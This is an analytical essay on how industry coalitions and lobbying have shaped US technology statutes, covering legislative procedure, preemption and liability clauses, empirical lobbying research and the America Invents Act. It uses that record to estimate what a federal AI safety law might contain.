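# How industry coalitions have shaped US technology laws, and what that predicts for a federal AI safety law

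## How a technology bill becomes law and what its main provisions do

Congress regulates technology mostly by statute, one industry or one problem at a time. Its technology laws include the internet statutes of the 1990s and the 2025 law on stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for dollars. Companies, trade associations and advocacy groups fought over the wording of these laws. A coalition is a set of groups that press for the same outcome on a bill, whether or not they have a formal organisation. Incumbents are the large, established companies in the market that a bill would regulate. Several states have passed laws on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and Congress has debated a national law without passing one. The way past coalitions changed bills offers limited evidence about what a national AI safety law would contain.

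Congress can remove or weaken individual provisions of a bill before passing it. Predicting what a law will contain therefore requires knowing who can change a provision, at what stage, and with how many votes.

### Who can change a clause

Many bills begin as a discussion draft, a text that a member or committee circulates for comment before anyone formally introduces it. The text is easiest to change at this stage, because the sponsor can rewrite any line without a vote. Lobbyists and advocates send in their own wording, and the public record need not show who asked for what. Only a member can introduce the finished bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*.

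The Speaker of the House then refers the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, while the Senate nearly always refers it to the one committee that handles its main subject. An AI bill that touched commerce, research and the courts could go to three House committees, each able to work only on its own portion. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair decides which ones get attention. The chair also chooses the text for the markup, the meeting where members propose and vote on amendments, and may use a new draft instead of the sponsor's version. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to approve the result, so much of the bargaining happens before the meeting.

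The majority party's leaders closely control a bill's text on the House floor. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote to pass. Otherwise the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of thirteen seats, writes a special rule for the bill, which typically lists the amendments members may offer or allows none. Adopting the rule can also change the bill's wording without a separate vote on the change.

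Senators have more freedom than House members to amend bills and much more power to obstruct them. Most Senate amendments need not concern the bill's subject. No Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so senators can stop one by threatening to prolong debate indefinitely (a filibuster). Ending debate requires cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, agree, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before a final vote by simple majority. In practice, 41 senators can block a bill (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*). They can also offer to let it through if its sponsors drop a clause. A single senator has less leverage, but the Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, and one objection forces it to use slower procedures.

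In the next Congress, an AI bill will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, even if the Democratic caucus is united. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, by the count in Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026). Fifty-one senators could abolish the 60-vote rule by setting a new precedent. But at least four members of the Democratic caucus publicly oppose abolition, and the caucus can lose only five votes, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). President Trump also keeps his veto until January 2029, and overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers. Tax and spending bills can pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, but strict limits on their content make the procedure poorly suited to safety rules.

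Both chambers must pass identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first's version. When it does not, the two may send amendments back and forth, or appoint a conference committee of members from each chamber to negotiate a single text, which neither chamber can then amend. Grossman (2006) found in *Tricameral Legislating* that conference committees had begun to add provisions that neither chamber had passed and remove ones that both had. Congress has convened few formal conferences in recent years, but leaders who settle differences privately have at least as much room to make such changes.

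Many provisions instead become law by being attached to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is nearly certain to enact, such as the annual defense bill. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) calls these proposals "hitchhikers" and finds that more Senate bills become law inside House measures than on their own. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) tracks the roughly 550 Senate bills per Congress that got past the committee stage between 2017 and 2023. The share that became law inside another measure rose from 7% (36 bills) to 18% (102 bills). Across both chambers, more bills now become law this way than as separate statutes, according to *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, the Center for Effective Lawmaking's summary of research by Volden, Wiseman and three colleagues.

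Attaching a clause to a larger package of legislation shifts power over the clause to the few members who assemble the package, though the committee that normally handles the subject can often keep it out. Other members then vote on the package as a whole. This route is attractive to a coalition that cannot win an open vote on its clause, but it is risky because an opponent needs to persuade only a handful of negotiators to strike the clause.

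Once both chambers agree, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Since overrides are rare, Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position before passing a bill. A veto threat can lead Congress to drop a clause months before any bill reaches the White House.

### What the provisions do

Most of the bargaining over technology bills is about nine kinds of provision. The clauses in the table are invented and simpler than real ones.

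| Provision | What it does | An invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Floor preemption | Overrides weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force | "No State may enforce a testing rule for AI models that is weaker than section 3." |
| Ceiling preemption | Also bars states from going further than the federal rule | "No State may impose a safety requirement on AI models in addition to, or different from, this Act." |
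| Savings clause | Lists state laws or legal claims that the statute leaves untouched | "This Act does not affect State laws on fraud or personal injury." |
| Safe harbor | Protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions | "A developer that follows an approved safety standard is not liable for a user's misuse of its model." |
| Duty of care | Obliges a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm | "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its models from causing serious injury." |
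| Private right of action | Lets an injured person, and not only the government, sue | "Any person whom a violation of this Act injures may sue for damages." |
| Third-party audit | Requires an outside body to examine a developer's models or safety practices | "Each year a developer shall hire an independent auditor to test its compliance with its safety plan." |
| Incident reporting | Requires a company to tell the government about serious failures | "A developer shall report any critical safety incident to the Secretary within ten days." |
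| Size threshold | Limits the law to companies or models above a certain size | "This Act applies only to developers with annual revenue above $200 million." |

Preemption, the override of state law by federal law, is the most intricate of these provisions. A federal floor combines an override with a savings clause that preserves stricter state laws (Duke University, 2022). Buzbee (2007) argues that floors and ceilings are not simple opposites. Under a floor, companies may still face several lawmakers and overlapping obligations, and ceilings, which bar stricter state laws, have been far less common (Buzbee, 2009). The distinction is worth fighting over partly because a company that sells nationwide gains little uniformity from a floor, since it still has to satisfy the strictest state.

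Both types assume that a federal standard exists. *Null Preemption* (Nash, 2010) examines the remaining possibility, in which federal action displaces state law without setting a federal standard. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), Congress has typically replaced the state rules it overrode with a federal one, and it seldom takes over a whole policy area.

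Small differences in the wording of a federal law can decide whether an accident victim has a case under state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a legal guide for Congress, explains how the Supreme Court has read common phrases in preemption clauses, which set out when federal law overrides state law. A ban on state requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones overrides a state rule even when a company could easily obey both. It generally leaves identical state requirements standing, and states may let injured people claim damages when a company violates them. The word "requirements" normally also covers common law duties, which judges develop through court cases. But in a dispute over boat safety, the Court read "a law or regulation" to cover only rules that a legislature or agency had enacted.

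Savings clauses vary in the same way. Adkins and colleagues distinguish clauses that disclaim any intent to override certain state laws, clauses under which obeying federal rules does not excuse a company from state liability, and clauses that preserve the remedies people already have. None of them guarantees that state law will survive, because courts can find that a federal statute overrides state law by implication, either because federal regulation fills the field or because the state law conflicts with it. In a car safety case, the Supreme Court relied partly on a savings clause to hold that the statute's preemption clause did not reach the victim's claims, but still held that federal law overrode those claims by implication.

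A bill's liability provisions can increase or limit a company's legal exposure. Under a duty of care, a court decides whether a company acted reasonably, usually after someone has been hurt. A safe harbor settles part of that question in advance by protecting companies that meet set conditions, and it is worth more to a company when those conditions are easier to meet. A private right of action lets individuals sue. Without one, the effect of a duty depends on how willing a federal agency or a state attorney general is to enforce it.

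The effect of audit and incident-reporting requirements depends mostly on who picks the auditor, who reads the results, what counts as an incident and when the reporting deadline starts to run. A size threshold determines how many companies must comply. Congress can also add a sunset, a date on which a provision expires automatically. One side will sometimes accept a provision with a sunset that it would refuse as permanent law.

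### Estimating what survives

A provision survives if it reaches the enacted text in some form. A coder starts from the earliest public version of a past bill, usually the discussion draft or the bill as introduced, and compares each provision with the final statute. The provision is "kept" if the duty is intact, "weakened" if Congress narrowed it or softened its enforcement, and "dropped" if it is gone. If a draft requires incident reports within ten days, a statute with the same deadline keeps the provision, one that only encourages companies to report weakens it, and one that doesn't mention incidents drops it. The labels apply the same way no matter who wanted the provision. For example, a ban on stricter state laws counts as weakened if it becomes a federal minimum that states can exceed, even though consumer groups may welcome the change.

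Kept and weakened provisions both count as survivals. If a type of provision survived in *k* of *n* enacted laws, a rough estimate of its chance in the next one is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. It adds one imaginary survival and one imaginary failure to the record. If audits had survived in 4 of 6 laws, the estimate would be 5/8, or 63%, slightly below the raw 67%. The correction matters most in short records. A provision that failed in all three of its cases gets 1/5, or 20%, instead of the raw zero, since three cases are too few to rule out survival.

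The formula assumes that, before we look at the cases, every survival rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Under that assumption, after 4 survivals in 6 cases, there is a 90% probability that the underlying rate lies between about 34% and 87%. That range is so wide that an estimate of 63% is hard to distinguish from 50%, and a ten-point difference between two provisions means very little.

The chances above assume that Congress passes a law. To help estimate whether it will, the coding also records each failed bill and the clauses over which it stalled. Counting only enacted laws would greatly overstate how often Congress passes bills and leave out the provisions that sank bills. A provision's chance of enactment is the chance that Congress passes a law multiplied by the provision's chance of surviving if it does. For illustration, if the chance of any law were 30%, a provision with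 a 63% chance of surviving would have about a 19% chance of enactment.

A bill's estimated chance of becoming law depends heavily on which bills are counted. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* database lists 19,315 measures introduced in the Congress of 2023–2024 and 275 completed, or 1.4%. That rate is too low for a serious AI bill, because most introduced bills never get a hearing and the count misses those that pass inside larger packages. Volden and Wiseman found that in each of three successive Congresses, 28% of the bills that passed the House became separate laws and another 7% to 12% became law inside other measures, for a total of more than one in three.

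The method has serious limits. The cases are few, and the same incumbents, trade associations and committee chairs appear in one bill after another. Because the cases are not independent, the real uncertainty is wider than the formula gives. They are also well-known cases, chosen because people fought over them, and provisions in quieter bills may fare differently. It is often unclear who wrote a provision. According to research listed by the Center for Effective Lawmaking, about 15% of the ideas in a set of enacted laws entered at the end of the process. Their sponsors could not be traced, and there is no early version to compare.

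A harder problem is that coding starts with the first public text. If a coalition persuaded the sponsor to soften a duty before the draft became public, the weaker version counts as kept. A provision that nobody proposed, because everyone expected a committee chair or 41 senators to block it, is not coded at all. Both effects understate industry influence and overstate the survival rates of provisions that industry opposes.

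## What statistical studies of lobbying have found

Congress may weaken a clause because an industry fought it, because a committee chair disliked it anyway, or because it never had enough votes, and a record of which provisions survived does not show which cause mattered. Political scientists and economists have tried to separate these causes by comparing what organizations wanted and spent with what Congress then did. Much of their data comes from the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires lobbyists above a small spending threshold to report how much they spend and which bills they target. The law does not require them to name the legislators they contact or report their spending on each provision, so researchers have to estimate both.

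### Most campaigns for change fail

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) used a random sample of organizations, whereas much research on lobbying starts from famous fights, which are unusual almost by definition. The researchers drew the organizations from disclosure reports, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid's payment rates for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side", and followed each issue for about four years.

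Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 of them after four. Of the 40 changes, the team classed 27 as significant, which generally meant that advocates of change got most or all of what they wanted, and 13 as modest. Opponents can block a change by winning at any one committee, in either chamber or at the White House. Advocates of change were also more divided. On 22 issues, rival sides pushed for different changes, whereas defenders of existing policy almost always united.

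This advantage belongs to whoever prefers current policy, which in AI is not always industry, because only states have passed safety laws. A group that wants mandatory federal testing and a company that wants Congress to override the state laws are both at a disadvantage, since both have to change existing policy. The desire to override state laws is central to Elliott, Ackerman and Millian's theory of why industries sometimes ask for federal regulation.

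Money predicted the winner poorly. For each issue, the team checked whether the side with more of a given resource got its way. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47% of the time. Across eight kinds of resource, the figure ranged from 45% to 56%, and none of the eight results differed reliably from 50%.

Money can help lobbyists win, but its effect is hard to detect because rich organizations often share a side with poor ones, and everyone on a side wins or loses together. A well-funded push for change also provokes a well-funded defense, so opposing sides tend to have similar resources. The team found large imbalances on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy won six of the seven issues where they had the advantage, while challengers won five of the twelve where they had it.

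The team then controlled for other factors and compared sides at the 20th and 80th percentiles of relative resources. Defenders at the 80th percentile had a 94% chance of success after two years, against 76% for those at the 20th. For challengers, the figures were 32% and 17%. After four years, the advantage of greater resources had shrunk for defenders and vanished for challengers. An industry that won a favorable policy decades ago now needs only to prevent change, and a study that begins in 1999 doesn't measure the influence that won it.

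The president's position mattered more than any organization's wealth. With other factors at typical values, defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. Challengers' chances fell from 24% to 6% when the administration defended existing policy. The raw counts behind these figures are small. Significant change came within four years on 8 of the 12 issues where the administration wanted change and on 3 of the 18 where it resisted. Applying the rule of succession to those counts gives estimated chances of significant change of 64% and 20%. Presidents probably prefer fights they expect to win, which would inflate the gap, but that preference seems unlikely to explain all of it.

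### Money moves the odds a little

An issue can contain many provisions, so these results reveal little about any one clause. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) studies individual provisions. Kang used software to match similar sections across bills and identified 538 distinct energy proposals in 445 bills that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, excluding spending bills. Congress enacted 45 of the proposals, or 8.4%, but only five of the bills. One solar tax credit failed with the energy bill that contained it and then became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout, so a researcher who followed only bills would have recorded it as a defeat.

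Kang sorted 42 large energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and worked out which of them lobbied for or against each proposal.

| Coalitions that lobbied | Proposals | Share that Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 0% |
| Supporters only | 225 | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 68 | 4.4% |
| Both | 167 | 13.8% |

In these figures, proposals with lobbying on both sides passed more often than those with supporters alone, probably because companies don't bother to fight proposals that have little chance of passing. Since a proposal's chances affect how much lobbying it attracts, a simple comparison of passage rates can't isolate the effect of lobbying. Researchers would ideally study an event that changed the amount of lobbying and nothing else, but such events are rare.

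Kang's answer was to model the choice itself. Each coalition decides whether to lobby on a proposal and how much to spend, given what the proposal is worth to it and what the other coalitions are doing. The proposal's chance of enactment is then

p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A),

where π is the chance without any lobbying, F is the combined weight of the supporters' spending and A is the combined weight of the opponents' spending. Each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. With Kang's estimates, $3 million from a single coalition makes F about 0.0005 or A about 0.012. If a provision starts with a 10% chance, $3 million in support raises it to about 10.04%, and $3 million in opposition lowers it to about 9.88%.

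On average, lobbying by all sides changed a proposal's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points, and the largest effect in the data was 0.4 points. Lobbying was still profitable because the proposals were worth so much. Kang estimates that the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, so a gain of a tenth of a percentage point was worth over $500,000. The coal coalition spent about $290,000 on each proposal it lobbied on. Average net returns were between 137% and 152% of spending, so a company can rationally spend heavily on lobbying that almost never decides the outcome.

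Lobbying money had more effect when spent against a proposal than for it. Where both sides lobbied, opponents lowered a proposal's chance of enactment by about 0.1 percentage points and supporters raised it by about 0.02, though Kang reports that this difference disappears under a different formula. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a similar pattern in the failed 2009 climate bill, the American Clean Energy and Security Act. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain. In the 98-issue sample, richer defenders of existing policy also did better than richer challengers. It is fairly likely, then, that a dollar spent against a clause has more effect than a dollar spent for it, but nobody has established how much more.

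Kang measures these tiny effects only from the point when a proposal appears in a bill, so the estimates leave out any influence over what legislators propose. Survival coding has the same limitation. The model also fits some of the data badly. It predicts that Congress would enact 5.4% of the proposals on which no coalition lobbied, but Congress enacted none of them.

Kang also tracked the 493 failed proposals for another four years. Congress enacted only two, both on preventing oil spills, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Policy changed more often in the 98-issue study, with changes on ten more issues in the second two years. The difference probably arises because Kang looked for the same proposals in later bills, while Baumgartner and colleagues followed the underlying dispute, which can lead to a new law long after the original wording has been dropped.

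### Lobbying as help for allies

The small effects make more sense if most lobbying is meant to help allies rather than change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) addresses why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if the aim were to buy or win votes. It models lobbying as a matching grant. Legislators have limited staff and time, so working on one bill leaves less for others. A lobbyist who supplies policy analysis, political intelligence and draft wording lets a sympathetic legislator do more work on a bill with the same resources. The help is useful only if the legislator also puts in effort, so there is little point in giving it to an opponent.

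On this account, lobbying should mainly affect how hard allies work on a clause, and much less how they vote. In one of the Baumgartner team's interviews, a lobbyist complained that an ally in Congress had voted the right way but "did not twist arms", because the legislator wanted campaign money from business and especially from high-tech companies. If the lobbyist was right, the hope of donations reduced the legislator's effort but did not change his vote.

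The rival view is that groups trade money or favors for votes. *Lobbying and Democracy*, a 2025 draft, explains that if this is true, groups should concentrate on legislators who disagree with them. Serlin and You (2026) note that this exchange model dominates research on trade policy, but argue that it conflicts with much of the evidence on how lobbying works. Direct tests are difficult because disclosure reports do not list the legislators lobbied. One workaround is to assume that lobbyists contact the politicians they donate to.

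Politicians are more likely to be involved in the bills a firm lobbies on if the firm has previously donated to them. In *Systemic and Sequential Links between Campaign Donations and Lobbying*, Kim and Stuckatz compared firms that had given to a politician with similar firms that had not. The politician was 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to be involved in bills the donor firms later lobbied on, particularly through committee work. They argue that companies give to legislators whom they expect to matter to them. That fits the subsidy account, but it also means that a donation may identify a legislator who would have been involved anyway.

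Clients pay a great deal for access. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% immediately and stayed down, and the drop was larger if the senator had held more powerful committee seats. The lobbyist's expertise did not change when the senator left, so the drop is good evidence that clients were paying for the connection. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that lobbyists follow the politicians they know to new committees. It also found a group of experts to whom politicians of both parties listen, but connections earned a more consistent premium than expertise. Both studies measure what clients pay, not whether they got the laws they wanted, and Kang suggests that much of the benefit may go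 to the lobbyists themselves.

Lobbyists can also help a committee chair decide which bills are worth the committee's time by showing that a bill has enough support to pass. Among more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, committees favored those backed by organizations from varied industries and causes. Bills backed by large coalitions of similar groups, or by coalitions that gave heavily to campaigns, had no such advantage. This pattern suggests that a bill supported by AI developers, insurers and child-safety groups has better prospects in committee than one supported by ten AI companies. The association was stronger for the majority party's bills and under divided government, which the next Congress will have. But it doesn't establish that varied support influences committees, because a bill with broad appeal might attract both a varied coalition and a hearing even if the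 chair never looked at the list of supporters.

### Small amendments and the rules that follow

Lobbyists seem to have more influence over small clauses than over whether bills pass. *Buying Amendments?* (McKay 2019) studied "micro-legislation", small provisions that serve a narrow interest, in the drafting of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. McKay compared the written preferences of 866 groups with 564 amendments that senators offered in committee, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*. She used plagiarism-detection software to find requests whose wording reappeared in the amendments. *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, a related conference paper by McKay, reported that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times more likely than others who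 lobbied the committee to have their requests introduced as amendments.

The matching text is good evidence that lobbyists' words reach senators' drafts. The comparison of fundraisers is weaker evidence, since lobbyists presumably raise money for senators who already like their cause. An offered amendment may also never become law, and senators can offer one as a favor while expecting it to fail.

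Carlson (2025), in *Statutes and Special Interests*, looked for the same kind of influence on a less prominent subject, Native American affairs. She compared the testimony of 2,137 witnesses on 108 bills, from two Congresses about two decades apart, with the amendments that followed. Carlson, too, treats amendments as a way for advocates to change what statutes say, but she acknowledges that earlier research offers little evidence that special interests get most of what they request.

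In *Three Essays on Lobbying* (2014), Hye Young You analyzed more than 633,000 lobbying reports from 1998 to 2012 and found that almost half of the lobbying on specific bills took place after Congress had passed them. By then, companies were trying to influence the agency rules that settle what a statute leaves unclear. Counting the provisions that survive in a law can therefore be misleading. A clause that requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" counts as kept, even if an agency later defines the term so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. Some opponents may accept a vague clause because it can be narrowed later.

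You's figure measures lobbying activity, not how often companies got the rule they wanted. The composition of a coalition may also matter at this stage. Dwidar, whose research features in the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, found that coalitions made up of different kinds of organizations change agency policy.

### Public attention and the influence of business

Businesses are often on both sides of an issue. *American Business and Political Power* (Smith 2000) examined postwar lawmaking and found that even when businesses were united, they lost unless the public backed them. The issues that unite companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media coverage, so voters form opinions about them. These issues tend to unite companies' opponents too. In the 98-issue sample, business won nine of its 11 fights with labor unions, but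 only nine of 16 against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations.

Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, argues that business power falls as public attention rises. Few voters follow dull technical questions, and legislators and journalists tend to defer to the companies that understand them. Culpepper's cases concern the rules for corporate control in Europe and Japan, so the argument may not apply to Congress. Culpepper returned to it a decade later in *Quiet politics in tumultuous times* and concluded that low-visibility lobbying was still thriving despite the rise of noisier, populist politics. The thesis *Frankensteins Bills* is consistent with this argument. It found that sections straying from a bill's stated purpose were associated with high lobbying spending, except on issues that attracted a lot of public attention.

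Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between an issue's prominence and policy change (0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four). Prominence may still affect who wins, though the cause could run the other way, because companies with an unpopular request have reason to make it quietly.

Gilens and Page (2014) wrote the most famous study of business influence, *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 to estimate how closely adoption tracked the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and organized interest groups, holding the other groups' preferences constant. They concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence".

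Critics of Gilens and Page replied that average and affluent citizens usually want the same things, which leaves few cases for separating their influence. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) reports a simulation in which Gilens and Page's method badly understated the influence of average citizens. Bashir also found that when the two groups disagreed in the original data, each got its way about equally often. Gilens and Page disputed the simulation. In *You Don't Come into My Journal, Drop a Causal Inference Challenge, and Leave*, Pepinsky (2014) thought their conclusion matched how American democracy works but doubted that their analysis could establish cause.

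Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, disputed a related claim by Gilens, that the affluent are twice as likely to see policies they strongly favor adopted. Enns calculated that the claim rests on 5.1% of the data, and that if middle-income people had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that ordinary citizens often win only because richer people happen to agree with them, and that this is not influence. The debate was continuing in May 2026. Enns maintained that the data cannot support headlines such as "Rich people rule!", and the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?*, wondered whether readers had ever taken such claims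 as more than relative.

Gilens and Page's finding about business groups matters more for the provisions of a technology bill than their finding about income. They relied heavily on the positions of lobbies in *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" list. Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues and found that having more Power 25 members on a side did not help it win. Power 25 groups opposed one another on 17 of those issues. The two samples differ greatly because Gilens and Page drew their issues from polls, which ask about prominent questions, while Baumgartner and colleagues drew theirs from lobbyists, who mostly work on obscure ones. Neither result reliably predicts what will happen to a particular clause.

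### How far the findings apply to single provisions

The best-supported finding is that proposals usually fail. They failed 59% of the time over four years in the 98-issue sample, and 92% of the time over two years for energy provisions. This helps estimate whether Congress will pass any AI law, but it is much less useful for predicting what the law would contain, because once a package is almost certain to pass, existing policy loses most of its protection, and a clause stays in unless someone persuades the negotiators to remove it.

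The estimated effect of the White House's position is very large, although the estimate comes from 30 issues around the turn of the century. If the president openly opposes a provision, its estimated chance of survival should be well below the historical rate.

There is moderate evidence that lobbying against a bill is more effective than lobbying for one. This implies that a duty an industry fights is less likely to become law than a protection the same industry requests, even if both have equally determined backers. Spending alone cannot explain much of that gap, since the effects Kang found are fractions of a percentage point. Knowing which side the committee leaders favor is more useful for a forecast than knowing which side spent more. A varied coalition helps a bill get a committee's attention, but evidence is lacking that it protects a clause in the final negotiations.

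The evidence on public attention is weaker, because it comes from historical cases and correlations, but it is the most relevant to how a law is worded. If it holds, companies will lose more often on questions that voters notice, such as whether AI developers have any safety duty at all, and win more often on definitions, deadlines and thresholds. Congress would then weaken popular provisions more often than it drops them. The 98-issue study is a reason for caution, because it found twice as many significant changes as modest ones. But the team judged each issue as a whole, so a law could count as a significant change even if many of its clauses were weaker than its sponsors wanted.

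## How incumbents and startups have allied and split over technology laws

Companies in the same industry often lobby against each other. Studies of lobbying usually take each side's goals as given, so they don't explain why one technology company asks for a rule that another opposes. Economists have several explanations, and four fights between 2011 and 2025 offer a rough test of them.

### Why companies in one industry want different laws

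The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 50 million customers $2 each and gives five companies $20 million each. Any of the companies could sensibly spend millions of dollars to get the rule adopted, but a customer would have little reason to spend an afternoon fighting it to save $2, especially since customers who did nothing would also save the money if the rule were defeated.

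George Stigler, another economist, applied this idea to regulation in a 1971 article. According to ProMarket (2021), he drew on Olson's point that a compact group of producers will out-organize consumers, and concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" for its own benefit. A second ProMarket essay, a fifty-year retrospective on the article, praises it but argues that Stigler overclaims.

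Sam Peltzman's version is less absolute. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition, because large companies bear the cost of compliance more easily. His examples are the federal requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. A $2 million annual audit would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, and 10% at a company with $20 million.

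A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyzed how companies gain by making their competitors less efficient. Suppose a rule costs a large company $1 per customer and its smaller rivals $5, and the rivals raise their prices by $4. The large company can raise its price by $4 too and earn $3 more on each customer it keeps. An incumbent may therefore support a strict rule and oppose any exemption for small competitors.

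Companies rarely argue for a rule on those grounds, and they may not need to. Yandle described in *Bootleggers and Baptists* why some people seek the protection that regulation can provide. The title refers to laws that banned Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers did so because they could sell illegal liquor with less competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also enriched the bootleggers. Yandle noted in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that scholars had since used the idea to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

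The theory is hard to test on any single bill, because a company that sincerely wants a safety rule and one that wants to burden its rivals will both ask for the same clause. Olson and Stigler were mostly describing a compact industry facing a scattered public. In fights over technology bills, both sides are often well organized, and the theories then predict what each side wants better than they predict who wins.

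### Patent reform without the damages clause

A drug usually depends on one patent or a few, while an electronic device may depend on hundreds. Drug makers therefore want courts to award a large share of revenue when someone infringes a patent, and technology companies want a small one (Claims Journal, 2011). CCIA, a trade association of computer and internet companies, compared the dispute to whether the owner of a windshield-wiper patent should collect on the wiper or the whole car (*In Depth*, 2010). In September 2007 the House voted 220–175 for a bill that would have limited damages to the value an invention added to earlier technology. The Senate version stalled amid criticism of the damages clause and conflict over other provisions.

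By early 2011 Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, was proposing a milder bill that would have judges decide which methods of calculating damages a jury could consider. Technology companies split over it. Microsoft supported the bill alongside the drug and biotechnology trade associations, while Dell and Cisco opposed it.

Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate voted 97–2 on March 1, 2011, to remove the damages clause and a clause meant to stop patent owners from steering lawsuits to friendly courts. The technology sector had started the campaign for reform but now largely opposed the bill. The White House supported it with or without the two clauses.

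The same amendment added a temporary procedure for challenging business-method patents at the Patent Office, a cheaper alternative to court. Banks had long complained about such patents. chimerabio's *Intense lobbying surrounding AIA highlights importance of changes to US patent system* (2011) summarizes a report that listed two financial trade associations among the organizations with the most lobbyists on the bill. Senator Mark Pryor worried on the floor that the procedure revived an earlier proposal aimed at check-processing patents. Leahy replied that it did not target specific patents, according to the Congressional Record's *Patent Reform Act of 2011* (2011). We can't tell from lobbying reports who wrote the clause, but the episode fits the finding that narrow interests do best with small provisions.

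The Senate passed the bill 95–5 on March 8. Leahy's list of supporters that day included drug makers, manufacturers and their Coalition for 21st Century Patent Reform, but not the technology companies' Coalition for Patent Fairness. By June 22, a list of the House bill's supporters in the Congressional Record (2011) included both coalitions. The House passed its version 304–117 the next day. BioCentury's *House passes patent reform bill* (2011) reported that the House also weakened a clause that would have let the Patent Office spend all the fees it collects. The office would instead have to wait for Congress to release any excess. The Senate accepted the House version 89–9 on September 8, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Senate Sends Patent Reform to President's Desk* (2011), and President Obama signed the America Invents Act eight days later.

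Technology companies had less reason to keep fighting over damages because courts were already giving them some of what they wanted. In January 2011 an appeals court threw out a common damages formula that started from 25% of the infringer's profits. In a statement quoted by the law firm Fish & Richardson, House Judiciary Committee chair Lamar Smith cited court decisions to explain why the House bill also omitted damages provisions. Burk's *Patent Reform in the United States* (2012) argues that the bill could move only because judges had settled many of the disputes that had blocked it for seven years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Leahy-Smith America Invents Act* attributes a similar view to some observers.

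The omission was therefore not a complete victory for drug makers, because the enacted law also contained smaller gains for companies that often face patent suits. It restricted lawsuits against many companies at once and protected businesses that had already been using an invention commercially. For coding purposes, though, Congress dropped the damages clause, and Burk thought the final law barely resembled the original reform plan.

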